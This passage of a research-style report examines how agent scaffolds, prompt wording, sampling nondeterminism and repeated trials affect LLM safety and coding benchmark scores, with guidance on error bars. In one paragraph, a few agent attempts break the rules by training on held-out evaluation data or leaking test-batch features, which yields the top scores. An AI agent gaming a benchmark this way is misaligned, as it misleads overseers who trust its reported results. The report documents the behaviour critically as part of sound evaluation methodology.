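Gringras preregistered his hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data, and he listed his later departures from the plan. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, a program extracted the chosen letter. For the fourth benchmark, software removed traces of the scaffold from the replies before a language model judged them, so that the judging was blind. He also decided in advance to count a scaffold as equivalent to direct calls only if the interval around the difference stayed within two percentage points either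 way.

Pooled over all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of replies to direct calls were safe. Map-reduce lowered this by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered it by 0.8 points, within the margin. At face value, the map-reduce result means that splitting a task among workers makes models less safe.

The prompts suggest another explanation. Markers for answer options, such as "(A)", appeared in half of the 150 traced prompts for the splitting step, but in only eight of the 423 traced prompts to workers. The final call received the full question with its options, so it had to choose a letter using the workers' answers to other questions.

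Suppose a BBQ passage says that a nurse and a builder arrived late for a meeting, and asks which of them had forgotten about it. The options are the nurse, the builder and "cannot be determined", which is the correct answer. A scaffold might give a worker only the sub-question "Which of the two is more likely to have forgotten?" The worker would naturally name one of them, and the final call may adopt that wrong answer.

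### What the averages hide

The small average effects of the other two scaffolds conceal larger ones. The changes from direct calls, in percentage points and counting only items scored in both configurations, were:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

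Only four of these 12 results meet the two-point standard for equivalence. The multi-agent scaffold's average is close to zero mainly because a gain on TruthfulQA offset much of a loss on BBQ.

Averaging over models can be just as misleading. Map-reduce appears to have no effect on sycophancy, but the share of items on which each model resisted the user's opinion was:

| Base model | Direct calls | Map-reduce | Change in points |
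|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

(Gringras excluded Gemini 3 Pro's sycophancy results because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered those items.)

The sub-questions also sometimes left out the user's politics, values or opinions, which may explain part of this pattern. Each sycophancy item describes the user, but Opus's sub-questions repeated these details on 50.4% of items and Llama's on 25.8%. Llama resisted the user's opinion 35.8% of the time when its sub-questions left these details out, compared with 12.4% when they included them. Workers can't easily defer to an opinion that isn't in their sub-questions. But the two groups contain different items, and the final call always included the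 full description, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Gringras also calculates that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. The benchmark was bound to explain more because the benchmarks define safety differently and vary widely in difficulty, with 90.8% of direct replies counting as safe on BBQ and 33.8% on the sycophancy items. The scaffold can still have a large effect for a single model on a single benchmark. For example, DeepSeek's scores on TruthfulQA differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst configurations.

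### How much of the loss comes from the format

Question format is a confound when one scaffold keeps the answer options and another loses them, because format alone can change a score. Gringras gave five models 220 items both as multiple-choice and as open-ended questions. On the open-ended versions, the models scored 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 4.8 higher on BBQ. They scored 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, probably because they could no longer recognise the right answer in a list.

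Other research also finds that format affects results, in either direction. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that scores depend on the format and scoring procedure as well as the question's content. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark of audio comprehension, models were right only in the multiple-choice version in 19% of cases and only in the open-ended version in 6%. On one item, all five models answered the open-ended version correctly, but four chose a more dramatic wrong answer in the multiple-choice version. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) found that two small models sometimes refused open-ended questions about hazardous topics but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions.

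The format effect alone can't explain map-reduce's losses. Map-reduce did worst on BBQ and TruthfulQA, yet asking open-ended questions raised scores on both. If map-reduce had only turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, its scores should have gone up. The problem may instead lie in the last step, where the model has to fit the workers' answers to options the workers never saw.

The most direct evidence comes from a version of map-reduce that passed the answer options to every worker, which Gringras tested on samples from TruthfulQA and BBQ. In the first version of his results, Opus scored 89.0% in direct calls, 75.0% with ordinary map-reduce and 87.5% with the options restored. Restoring them therefore recovered 12.5 of the 14 lost points, or 89% of the loss. GPT-5.2 recovered only 40% of its loss, and two other models fell in between. Llama, which had lost only five points,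 scored slightly lower with the options restored than with ordinary map-reduce.

Gringras concluded in a post that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding", partly because scaffolding made no difference within either format. But the scaffold he tested there sent the whole question to every call, so the comparison couldn't show what happens when the options are missing. The October revision is rightly more cautious, saying that the format tests can't determine how much of the overall loss comes from the missing options and that the restoration test covered only two of the four benchmarks. Missing options are probably an important cause of the loss, but their share of it is unknown and seems to vary by model.

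The effect of format is also hard to separate from the effect of scoring. A program extracted the letters from multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, and a lenient judge would have raised open-ended scores. The drop on MMLU makes it unlikely that the judge was lenient on every benchmark, but each benchmark had its own grading instructions, so the judge could still have been lenient on sycophancy. The estimates have also changed a lot. The format effect on BBQ fell from 16.2 points in February to 4.8 in October, because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3% while the open-ended score stayed at 99.2%. The range of 5 to 20 points is best read as the combined effect of format and scoring.

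Some of the safety loss measured under map-reduce comes from answers with no readable choice rather than from unsafe choices. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, answers without a readable choice made up 5.7% of Opus's map-reduce answers, compared with 0.3% in direct calls. Opus's loss is 14.7 points if these count as unsafe and 10.7 if they are left out. A configuration error may also have cut off some answers by limiting every call to 1,024 output tokens, half of what Gringras had planned for the scaffolds.

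### Each scaffold's own instructions

The scaffolds also had different prompts, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of their architecture. The critic's prompt included an instruction to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false answers, and direct calls had no equivalent.

Gringras examined this with three chains that made the same four calls but gave different review instructions. He ran them with all six models on 300 BBQ items and 300 TruthfulQA items. With minimal instructions, every model's BBQ score stayed within four points of its score in direct calls. With aggressive instructions to look for bias, every model's BBQ score fell, from a drop of 2.3 points for Opus to 22.0 points for Mistral. Aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by up to 18.7 points.

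Most of the loss on BBQ came from items where the passage does contain the answer. On those items, the share of "cannot be determined" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. The prompt still included the question, but an instruction to suspect bias had in effect raised the standard of evidence for answering it. Under the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy on such items similarly fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. That scaffold's loss on BBQ may therefore come more from the critic's instructions than from having a critic, but testing that would require running the same critic with a neutral prompt.

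### When a book becomes a song

A scaffold can also change a question that isn't multiple choice. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) had four models look up simple facts: the publication years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, economic growth rates and the launch years of products. In one scaffold, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, an orchestrator had to pass each item to an executor, a second agent that ran the same model and did the searching. In a third, the orchestrator could choose whether to delegate.

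On facts from before the models' training cutoffs, the single agent and forced delegation both averaged 77% accuracy, and optional delegation averaged 74%. On newer facts, the single agent averaged 75%, forced delegation 66% and optional delegation 64%. Each executor had its own search allowance, so the delegating scaffolds could make more searches in total, and a tighter search budget doesn't explain the gap.

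One cause was that GPT-5 sometimes misidentified the work in its delegated requests. Asked when *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, came out, GPT-5 told the executor to find the release year of a song with the same title. The executor answered 2015, which was correct for the song. In another case, GPT-5 described a new novel as a film. The executor found the actual book three times in its search results but still guessed 1913. Under forced delegation, when GPT-5 added the type of work to a request, the type was correct 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for new ones.

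These errors don't account for the whole gap. Executors also ran into web pages that wouldn't load and didn't always report this to the orchestrator. Delegation didn't always hurt, since the Qwen model did better with forced delegation in six of eight conditions. An as-shipped score should still count these errors, because a user who asks about a book and gets the date of a song has received a wrong answer. But they don't show that the executor is bad at looking things up.

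### Reading what the model receives

Researchers can detect such changes by logging the full text of every model call, including calls to subagents, and comparing a sample with the original tasks. They can check whether the subject, conditions, answer options and required answer format all reached the model. Tasks on which the two scaffolds got different results are a good place to start. If something is missing, the researchers can restore it and rerun the same tasks, as Gringras did with the answer options.

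Reading the logs also catches errors in the test software. In a smaller test of commercial and open-source agent frameworks, Gringras's code left out the answer options on BBQ, so the models never chose "unknown" and the frameworks appeared to make them far more biased. The scoring program also mistook the word "I" at the start of long replies for an answer letter, which made CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK appear to differ by 48 points on factual questions. Fixing this reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the scoring mistake by reading the raw replies, after rerunning the statistics under many alternative assumptions had failed to reveal it.

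Nobody can read every prompt in a study with tens of thousands of trials, but a simple program can search all the logs for missing option letters. Changes of meaning are harder to detect automatically. A search for missing text would have missed the problem with the request about the song, because the title was still there. Stojanovska and colleagues used a language model to flag details that the orchestrator had added or altered, which is cheap enough to do for every request.

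## Why identical runs give different results

Even after a team has matched two scaffolds' prompts, budgets and machines, and checked that both give the model the full task, some tasks will switch between passing and failing when the team reruns either scaffold unchanged. This variation comes partly from how the model generates text and partly from the tools, networks and hosting services around it.

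### Drawing the next token

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability for each position in its output, and software draws one token at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of 1, they are unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding.

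Suppose the model assigns a probability of 55% to "search" as the next word and 45% to "check". At a temperature of 1, two runs will get different words 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5% of the time. Most tokens are more predictable, but a run contains thousands of them, so two runs almost never produce the same text.

### Rounding errors at temperature 0

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the same prompt can still give different outputs because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order in which the computer adds its terms. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 + 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which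 rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

The order of addition can depend on other people's requests, because servers process many requests together in a batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software chooses the order to suit the shape of the calculation, which changes with the batch. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines, an AI lab, which considers the constantly varying load on servers the main reason hosted models give inconsistent outputs.

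Rounding changes the output only when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" was the most likely next word in one run, but in another "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes running one prompt through a small Qwen model, first alone and then in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight, the output first differed from the original at token 58, but it stayed the same in the other three batches. Because the test used only one prompt, it doesn't show how often this happens.

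To measure the effect on scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that combined two types of graphics chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes. In BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 1.04 points on MATH500, another mathematics test. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviations fell to 0 and 0.12 points. The AIME figure is so high partly because the test has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. The researchers varied the set-ups deliberately, so these figures don't show how much reruns on one machine would vary. But people who use a hosted model can't tell whether their reruns use the same machine.

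### Tools, simulated customers and silent updates

An agent's environment can also change between runs. A web search may return different pages an hour later, a download may fail, or a test suite may run slowly enough to exceed its time limit. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, though it hasn't formally measured this effect. The company suggests running evaluations at several times of day and on several days.

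In benchmarks like τ-bench, the language model that plays the customer adds variation. The customer might give a booking number straight away in one trial but only a name in another, and the agent might then open the wrong booking. When a language model grades the answers, it can also grade the same answer differently each time.

A hosted model may also change without announcement. OpenAI says in its documentation on reproducible outputs that it may update its server configuration a few times a year, and it provides a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when this happens. Unlike random variation, an update affects all later runs in the same way. If a team tests scaffold A before an update and scaffold B after it, the update is a confound, and further runs of B won't remove it. Alternating between A and B would expose both to the same changes.

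### How a small difference grows

When a model answers a single question, a change in how it words its response often leaves the answer the same. An agent's runs have many more chances to diverge, because each token, and therefore each command, depends on all the tokens before it. The scaffold adds each command's output to the history, so once two runs have issued different commands, they are working from different information as well as different wording.

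Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced this process in a SWE-bench Verified task. The task was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a Python web framework, so that programs could loop over its pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B in the same small scaffold at temperature 0 began with 93 identical tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

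In the first run, the model then searched one file, whose location it had assumed. In the second, it searched the whole directory. The assumed location was right, but in the first run the model inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax, and the task failed. In the second run, the model examined more of the code, found the right place and passed.

Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the split at token 94. That is plausible, but the first run had found the correct file and made its fatal mistake later. If the agent had been restarted from just before that mistake, it might have passed. To measure how much the split mattered, researchers would have to restart the agent many times from each version of token 94 and compare the pass rates.

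Identical runs diverge early in almost every trial, typically within the first 1%, according to Bjarnason and colleagues. With DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B that its developers trained for coding, the median first difference between two runs came at token 5 after the shared prompt, or 0.5% of the way through the trial. Lowering the temperature to 0 delayed the median first difference to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview, and from token 9 to token 32 for Qwen3-32B.

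Most of these early splits don't change the result. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 15.5% of tasks in all five attempts and 52.9% in at least one, which means it never solved 47.1%. So 62.6% of tasks had the same outcome in all five attempts, even though the texts of those attempts diverged almost immediately. The score varies from run to run because of the other 37.4%, which the model solved in some attempts but not others.

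### Ten runs of the same configuration

To measure the effect on whole benchmark scores, Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings. The third model was Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. One scaffold, nano-agent, was their own minimal design, so none of the models could have been trained on it. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it in training. Each of the 12 configurations attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, making 60,000 trials in all.

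The table gives the average pass rate over ten runs, the standard deviation in percentage points, and the gap between the best and worst runs. The usual temperature was 0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2.

| Model and scaffold | Average, usual temperature | SD | Best minus worst | Average, temperature 0 | SD | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 | 2.2 | 16.4% | 1.2 | 3.6 |
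| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 | 5.0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 | 3.6 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 | 5.4 | 19.2% | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 | 3.2 | 63.8% | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 | 4.8 | 35.4% | 1.7 | 5.8 |

A single run of Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0 could have scored anywhere from 60.6% to 66.6%. Many papers claim improvements of two or three points from single runs, and a lucky run of an unchanged agent could produce a gain of that size.

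Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation in any configuration. Bjarnason and colleagues report that the standard deviation never fell and sometimes rose, which they find counterintuitive. But a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, so the increases could be due to chance.

Temperature 0 lowered the scores of one model, DeepSWE-preview, by 11.0 points in nano-agent and 15.2 in R2E-Gym. It also reversed the ranking of the two scaffolds with that model, as R2E-Gym was 3.0 points ahead at the usual temperature and 1.2 points behind at 0. A team that chose temperature 0 to make its comparison more exact would have compared the scaffolds under conditions that suit this model badly.

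Some score gaps between scaffolds are far too large to be explained by rerun variation. Devstral-2 scored 28.6 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym at its usual temperature, and the ranges of the two sets of runs were far apart. This doesn't show which part of the scaffold was responsible, since nano-agent allowed 500 tool calls per trial and R2E-Gym only 100.

Retrying helped every configuration. The largest improvement from one attempt to the best of five was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between the best and worst cases, but the gap in the DeepSWE-preview figures above is 37.4. Neither scaffold shortened or summarised its history, so the study can't show whether products that do so vary more.

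### Fifty-two attempts at one task

A pass rate doesn't show how much the quality of the work varies. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured this variation by giving agents the same machine-learning job repeatedly. The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and tries to improve it in up to 40 experiments. The score is the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the original program scores 0.7148.

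One experiment tested three scaffolds (Pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash). Each of the six configurations made 52 attempts with the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine. Excluding ten attempts that broke the task's rules, the configurations' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a span of 0.0095. The standard deviation within a typical configuration was 0.0107, so repeated attempts by one configuration varied more than the six averages did.

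Variation between identical runs makes small comparisons unreliable. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied pairs of scaffolds running the same model, comparing every possible set of three attempts from one scaffold with every possible set of three from the other. The scaffold with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, depending on the pair.

Almost all of the variation in scores came from differences in the quality of the programs the agents wrote, rather than from the scoring. Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, and the choice of test flights adds an uncertainty of about 0.0005. Within each configuration, attempts that used more computing time tended to score higher. Those that used little still ran all 40 experiments, but they tried methods that needed less computing time. The cost of identical attempts also varied.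 In an earlier round with three attempts per configuration, the most expensive typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest, and with Hermes and one DeepSeek model the costs were $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09.

Identical attempts also differed in whether they followed the rules. Five of the 312 trained the program on data reserved for evaluation, and another five calculated features from the batch of flights they were supposed to be scoring. The seven highest scores all came from these ten attempts. The highest was 0.8293, while the best attempt that followed the rules scored 0.7695. Anyone who reruns an agent and keeps the highest score therefore needs to check how the agent got it.

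The study covers only one task, so its numbers can't predict how much the overall score would vary on a 500-task benchmark, where good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel out. They are closer to the variation a developer would see on a single job.

### Long office tasks

Results can vary even more on long tasks with many dependent steps. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in real business software, such as accounting, personnel and customer-record systems. The agents work through a web browser, usually for more than 100 steps, and earn partial credit for each correct result.

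Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one task, handling an employee's grievance, three times and scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679. In the worst attempt, it did nothing that earned credit. In the middle one, it recorded the grievance and the employee's transfer but then stalled. In the best, it completed all the personnel work, entered both expenses and created three follow-up tasks, and failed only the part that involved event-booking software.

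In three attempts at an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. With only one attempt each, either model could have come out far ahead. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 all three times, so a model can be consistent and still score poorly.

Shi and colleagues attribute the swings to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as which application to open first or whether to keep trying a form that doesn't work. An agent that spends 50 steps on the wrong approach may not have enough steps left to finish. Early mistakes can also spoil later work. In another task, Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally registered a client company as an individual person, then attached the invoices and a payment to that record. The grading software looked for the company and couldn't find them, so the run lost 10 of the 33 available points.

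Shi and colleagues conclude that the environment can't have caused the variation, because the software returned to the same starting state before each attempt. The environment could still have differed after an identical start, since pages can load at different speeds and background processes can finish in a different order. The cases are also among the most striking in the study. Across the four models that had three attempts at each task, taking the best score instead of a single one raised the average by about eight points.

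### What makes a trial independent

Repeated trials are useful as evidence only if each one is a new attempt. A trial is independent if nothing that happened in another trial can affect its result. This takes three precautions:

1. Each trial starts in a fresh container, with the same files, software versions and data. Otherwise the second trial may find a bug that the first has already fixed.
2. The agent keeps no memory or files from earlier trials. This includes notes that the scaffold stores outside the project folder. Claude Code, for example, loads notes from earlier sessions, which could tell the agent how it solved the task last time.
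3. Researchers repeat a trial only after an infrastructure fault, such as a container that never started, and never because the answer was wrong.

The third rule has a large effect on scores. If every task has an even chance of passing and researchers quietly rerun each failed task once, the expected pass rate rises from 50% to 75%. Researchers should decide what counts as a fault before they see any results, apply the same rule to both scaffolds and report the number of repeats. Retries that the scaffold makes by itself during a trial don't count as repeats, because they are part of its design.

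Even in fresh containers, trials that run at the same time on one machine compete for its processors, and trials on the same afternoon may all use the same slow server. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave each attempt its own container and let nothing carry over, but they couldn't hold the hosted models constant. They checked for drift in a later set of 156 attempts with the larger GLM-5.3. The average scores of the first and second halves matched to four decimal places, which makes a gradual change in the service unlikely.

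### Fixing the seed

Instead of repeating trials, researchers could try to make the agent reproducible, so that anyone could get the published score. They could fix the seed, which is the number that starts the formula for the random draws, because the same seed should give the same draws. They could also set the temperature to 0.

Fixing the temperature and seed often can't make a hosted model's output fully repeatable. Anthropic says that its models aren't fully deterministic even at temperature 0. OpenAI promises only a "best effort" with seeds. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warns that outputs can vary even when the seed and system fingerprint match, and that they generally vary more when the limit on output length is higher. Some models don't offer these settings. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to many providers' models, Claude Fable 5.1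 rejects any temperature other than the default.

Researchers who host a model themselves can get closer to identical runs. Thinking Machines has published software that keeps the order of additions the same whatever the batch size, and used it to run a small Qwen model deterministically. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference but confirms that such software can produce identical outputs across repeated runs. A fully reproducible agent would also need recorded web pages, fixed tool timing and a simulated customer with its own seed.

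Reproducibility is useful for finding bugs and checking published results, but it doesn't show how good a scaffold is on average. With a seed that always reproduced the first run, the Django agent would fail that task every time, while with another seed it might always pass. Neither result would show how often the agent solves the task when the seed isn't fixed. Rerunning with the same seed would also give a standard deviation of zero, which readers could easily mistake for certainty.

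Giving two scaffolds the same seed does not remove chance from the comparison. Their prompts differ, so the model assigns different probabilities from the first token onwards, and the same random number can select a different token in each. Greedy decoding has a similar problem, because adding one harmless sentence to a prompt can lead the agent to act differently. Fixing the seed or temperature only determines which of the many possible runs the researchers see.

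## What averaging over repeated trials achieves

Running an agent several times and averaging the scores removes much of the luck in individual trials. Averaging can't remove the luck in the choice of tasks, because every rerun uses the same ones. If SWE-bench Verified happens to contain many bugs that suit one scaffold, that scaffold will look better in every run than it really is.

### Task noise and trial noise

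The standard error of an average is the standard deviation that average would have across many repetitions of the whole study. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions, so each imagined repetition uses new questions as well as new trials. This suits most readers, who want to know how an agent handles bugs in general.

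If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, the score from a single trial is 1 or 0, with variance *p*(1 − *p*). This variance is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, 0.09 when *p* is 90%, and zero when the agent always or never solves the task. Averaging *m* independent trials divides the variance by *m*.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. Let *V* be the variance of *p* across tasks, and *W* the mean of *p*(1 − *p*). The average score on a randomly drawn task then has a variance of *V* + *W*/*m*. Averaging over *N* independent tasks divides this by *N*:

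squared standard error = *V*/*N* + *W*/(*N* × *m*)

In this formula, *V*/*N* is the task noise and *W*/(*N* × *m*) is the trial noise, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls data noise and prediction noise, respectively. Running more trials per task reduces only the trial noise, while adding tasks reduces both.

*V* and *W* add up to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the overall pass rate, because one trial on a random task succeeds with probability *P*. If two agents have the same pass rate, the one that is more consistent from trial to trial must therefore vary more from task to task.

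### A worked example

Suppose a configuration passes 35% of 500 tasks on average, and its runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, as Bjarnason and colleagues measured for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym. Reruns use the same tasks, so this spread comes from trial noise alone. *W*/500 is therefore 0.015², which makes *W* 0.1125. The sum of *V* and *W* is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, which leaves 0.115 for *V*. In squared percentage points, the noise is:

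| Runs | Task noise | Trial noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.25 | 2.1 points |
| 2 | 2.30 | 1.13 | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 2.30 | 0.45 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.23 | 1.6 points |
| Infinitely many | 2.30 | 0 | 1.5 points |

Ten runs cost ten times as much as one but reduce the standard error by only a quarter. A single run of 1,000 similar tasks would have a standard error of 1.5 points, which is as low as any number of reruns of the original 500 could bring it.

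*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends spreading a fixed number of trials over as many tasks as possible. With 5,000 trials, the example's standard error would be 4.8 points for 50 tasks with 100 trials each, 1.6 for 500 tasks with ten each, and 0.7 for 5,000 tasks with one each. Once a team has used every task in the benchmark, it can only add more trials per task.

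Repeated trials help more if the team only wants to know how the agent does on these 500 tasks. The task noise then disappears from the formula, and ten runs reduce the standard error from 1.5 points to 0.5. Comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks gives part of this benefit, because some of the variation in task difficulty cancels out.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for more trials. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which the model's chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. *V* is then 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets the same half of the questions right every time. *W* falls to zero, but *V* rises to 1/4. A single run is as imprecise as before, and averaging over trials no longer helps, though it could have removed up to two thirds of the variance at the normal temperature.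 The example is simpler than an agent's task, and agents still vary at temperature 0, but lowering the temperature can turn trial noise into task noise in the same way.

### The intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues propose publishing the intraclass correlation alongside the pass rate. Researchers in medicine and psychology use this measure to assess how well repeated measurements agree. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

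intraclass correlation = *V*/(*V* + *W*)

The correlation is 1 if each task has the same outcome in every run and 0 if every task has the same chance of success. In the worked example, it is 0.115/0.2275, or about one half. This is rough because the usual error in a standard deviation from ten runs could put the correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

Results for individual tasks give a steadier estimate of *W*. The chance that a first attempt fails and a second succeeds is (1 − *p*) × *p*, so *W* is also the gain in the pass rate from one retry. The chance that two attempts give different results is twice as large. In the worked example, one retry would add about 11 percentage points, and two runs would give different results on about 22% of the tasks.

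*SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of its scaffold with GPT-4 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The average pass rate was 17.9% with one attempt and 23.9% with two, so *W* was about 0.06. That implies a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.4 points, but the six scores had a standard deviation of only 0.5. The scores were probably this close by chance, although such a small spread would be unusual. A team that relied only on those six scores would have concluded that the agent was much more consistent than it was.

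Mustahsan and colleagues ran two OpenAI models with web search on the GAIA validation questions, 64 times each. The "disagreement" columns below, calculated from their results, give the chance that two trials of the same question have different outcomes.

| GAIA level | GPT-4o accuracy | Correlation | Disagreement | GPT-5 accuracy | Correlation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 22.7% | 0.56 | 16% | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% |
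| 2 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 12% | 54.2% | 0.75 | 13% |
| 3 (hardest) | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |

The intraclass correlation depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent, so it can rise while an agent becomes less repeatable. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 is far more consistent than GPT-4o on the hardest questions because its correlation is twice as high, but its outcomes also differ between trials twice as often. GPT-4o fails nearly all these questions nearly every time, so its outcomes are easy to predict. Its correlation is low because the questions hardly differ in how often it solves them.

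Mustahsan and colleagues also argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation improves too, but the formula for the standard error doesn't support this. On FRAMES, the question set that Tran and Kiela also used, GPT-5 with search scored 77.3% with a correlation of 0.50, and GPT-4o with search scored 63.5% with 0.74. The lower correlation means GPT-5's result on a given question is harder to predict. Whether its 14-point lead is real depends on the lead's size relative to its standard error.

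Their advice to use 8 to 16 trials per question for structured tasks, and at least 32 for complex ones, also needs correcting. They found that the estimated correlation falls as trials accumulate, from 0.686 with two trials to 0.629 with 64 for GPT-5 on the hardest questions. They attribute this to regression to the mean. But they estimate *V* from the spread of the questions' average scores, which still contain some trial noise. With two trials, that noise alone would raise the estimate to about 0.685. Subtracting it would remove most of the decline, so the decline isn't a good reason to run so many trials.

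### Counting every trial as new evidence

A common mistake is to treat all *N* × *m* trials as independent, even though ten attempts at one bug provide much more information about that bug than about others. In the worked example, ten runs give 5,000 trials, and the usual formula for independent results gives a standard error of √(0.2275/5,000), or 0.7 points, and a 95% interval of 33.7% to 36.3%. The correct interval for new tasks of the same kind is 31.9% to 38.1%, more than twice as wide.

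The standard error for the original 500 tasks is 0.5, so the figure of 0.7 is wrong for them too. It would be right for 5,000 different tasks with one trial each.

Mustahsan and colleagues print the mistaken formula in their paper but didn't use it for their tables. With 50 questions and 64 trials per question, the formula would have given GPT-5's FRAMES score a margin of ±1.5 points. The published interval is 68.9% to 85.8%, a margin of ±8.5 points.

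Miller's solution is to average the trials of each task, then calculate the standard error as the standard deviation of those *N* averages divided by √*N*. This standard error includes both kinds of noise without requiring separate estimates of *V* and *W*.

The same mistake can occur with tasks when they come in groups. Miller cites DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, and an agent that handles Django's code well probably has an advantage on all the Django bugs. The 1.5-point floor in the worked example assumes independent tasks, so it may be too low for bugs in other projects, and 12 projects are too few to estimate the correction well.

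### Reporting the best run

Reporting the best of several runs makes trial noise look like improvement. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this adds 2.3 points, so an agent with a true average of 35% would have a reported score of about 37.3%. The best of three runs adds 1.3 points, and the best of 20 adds 2.8. Bjarnason and colleagues report that the ten real runs behind this example averaged 34.4% and that the best scored 37.0%.

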